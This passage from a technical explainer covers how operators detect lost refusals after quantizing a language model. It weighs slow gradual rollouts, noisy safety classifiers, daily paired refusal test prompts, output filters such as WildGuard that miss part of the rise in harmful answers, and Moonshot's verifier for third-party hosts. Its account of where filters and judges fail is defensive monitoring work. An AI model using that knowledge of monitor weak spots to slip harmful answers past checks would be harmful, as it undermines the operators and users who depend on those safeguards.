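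A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad configuration reaches, but it is a slow way to detect a drop in refusals. If the service above sends 1% of its traffic to the new configuration, that configuration receives only about 10 harmful requests a day. The operator needs about 140 harmful requests for each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 85%, which would take two weeks.

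Those requests are also hard to find. A safety classifier that catches nine of the ten harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 100 harmless requests a day. Only about one flagged request in twelve would be harmful, so someone has to review each one to confirm it. Privacy rules may prevent this review. Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could read conversations, which protected users but slowed the investigation.

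Test prompts sent through the live service avoid both problems. Each day, the operator can send 100 prompts that the baseline refused, using the same route as customers' requests, and compare the answers with the stored ones. This would take about 20 GPU-minutes for the models in the example. Anthropic also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, to catch faults such as the routing error. Daily tests can still miss a fault that affects few requests. If a fault affected 0.8% of traffic, 100 prompts would reach the faulty servers less than once a day on average.

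Rollback needs preparation too, because the old configuration uses more memory. If long conversations stored in a 4-bit cache fill a GPU's memory, the same GPU can't hold them all in a 16-bit cache. The operator needs spare hardware, a plan to turn some users away, or an intermediate format that has already passed the tests.

### Whether filters make the refusal test less necessary

Many services can also block harmful content outside the model. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user.

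Some evidence suggests that an output filter could make up for lost refusals. In the cache study's human-labelled sample, WildGuard recognized 62 of the 68 answers that gave harmful help. At that rate, a filter would stop about 46 of 50 newly harmful answers. A separate filter also doesn't use the main model's compressed cache, so the same rounding error can't disable both.

Xu and colleagues warn that filters "may not reliably compensate" for lost refusals, but they didn't test this. Kaya's results give a better reason for doubt. For 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B, the judge model detected only about a third of the rise in harmful answers that human labels showed. That judge wasn't built as a filter, and Kaya had supplied the opening of each answer, but a filter with the same weakness would miss many of the new harmful answers. Filters may also do worst on subtle requests, where compressed models probably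 lose the most refusals.

A good filter makes each lost refusal less harmful and could justify a looser limit. The operator still has to measure how many refusals disappear and how many of the new answers get past the filter, by scoring the answers before and after filtering. This adds little computation because the model generates the answers only once. The judge must be a different classifier from the filter, since otherwise a harmful answer that the filter misses would also count as safe in the test. The filter also needs a test on harmless requests, and if the operator quantizes it to save memory, it needs its own comparison with a baseline.

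### Checking third-party hosts

Some customers use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, and can't see which configuration the host runs. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, has published tools for checking such hosts. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check for this. It reports results for tool calls, in which the model sends a request to another program.

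EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adapted version of the tool, which sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the host's tool calls with stored results from Moonshot's own service. A paired refusal test has a similar design but compares refusals instead of tool calls. The tool can also expose faults unrelated to precision. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer used it to check Kimi K2 on vLLM, and the main advice is to use a version of the model with an updated chat template.

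Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Basic image input |
| MMMU Pro | Image preprocessing |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, to expose cache bugs and damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and whether the calls are valid |
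| SWE-Bench | Programming as an agent |

The full set of six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of them measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a configuration that refuses far less than Moonshot's own. Adding a refusal set would probably take little compute by comparison, since the AIME check alone samples 32 answers to each problem, with a limit of 98,304 tokens per answer.

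Moonshot traced many of the odd scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, but it also found widespread differences between hosts, which it attributes to their engineering. It plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can run tests before customers use the models.

These checks would be easier to interpret if operators disclosed their configurations. VESSL's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a page for a quantized checkpoint, gives enough detail that another operator could reproduce most of the configuration. The name specifies 4-bit weights with FP8 activations, and the launch command specifies an e4m3 cache and the serving program. Some labels may be false, however. In a forum discussion of the *Kimi vendor verifier*, a commenter who runs a gateway to hosted models claims to have removed all third-party hosts because some were lying about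 their quantization, though this account is unverified. A customer who doubts a host's label can use the paired refusal test to compare the host with the developer's own service, if there is one, without knowing the host's settings.

These documents don't address whether a law or technical standard requires a new safety test after quantization. An operator in a regulated field should ask whether a change of precision counts as a change to the system that a regulator or customer approved. If a contract promises that the service meets the developer's published safety results, that promise may no longer hold once the operator quantizes the model.
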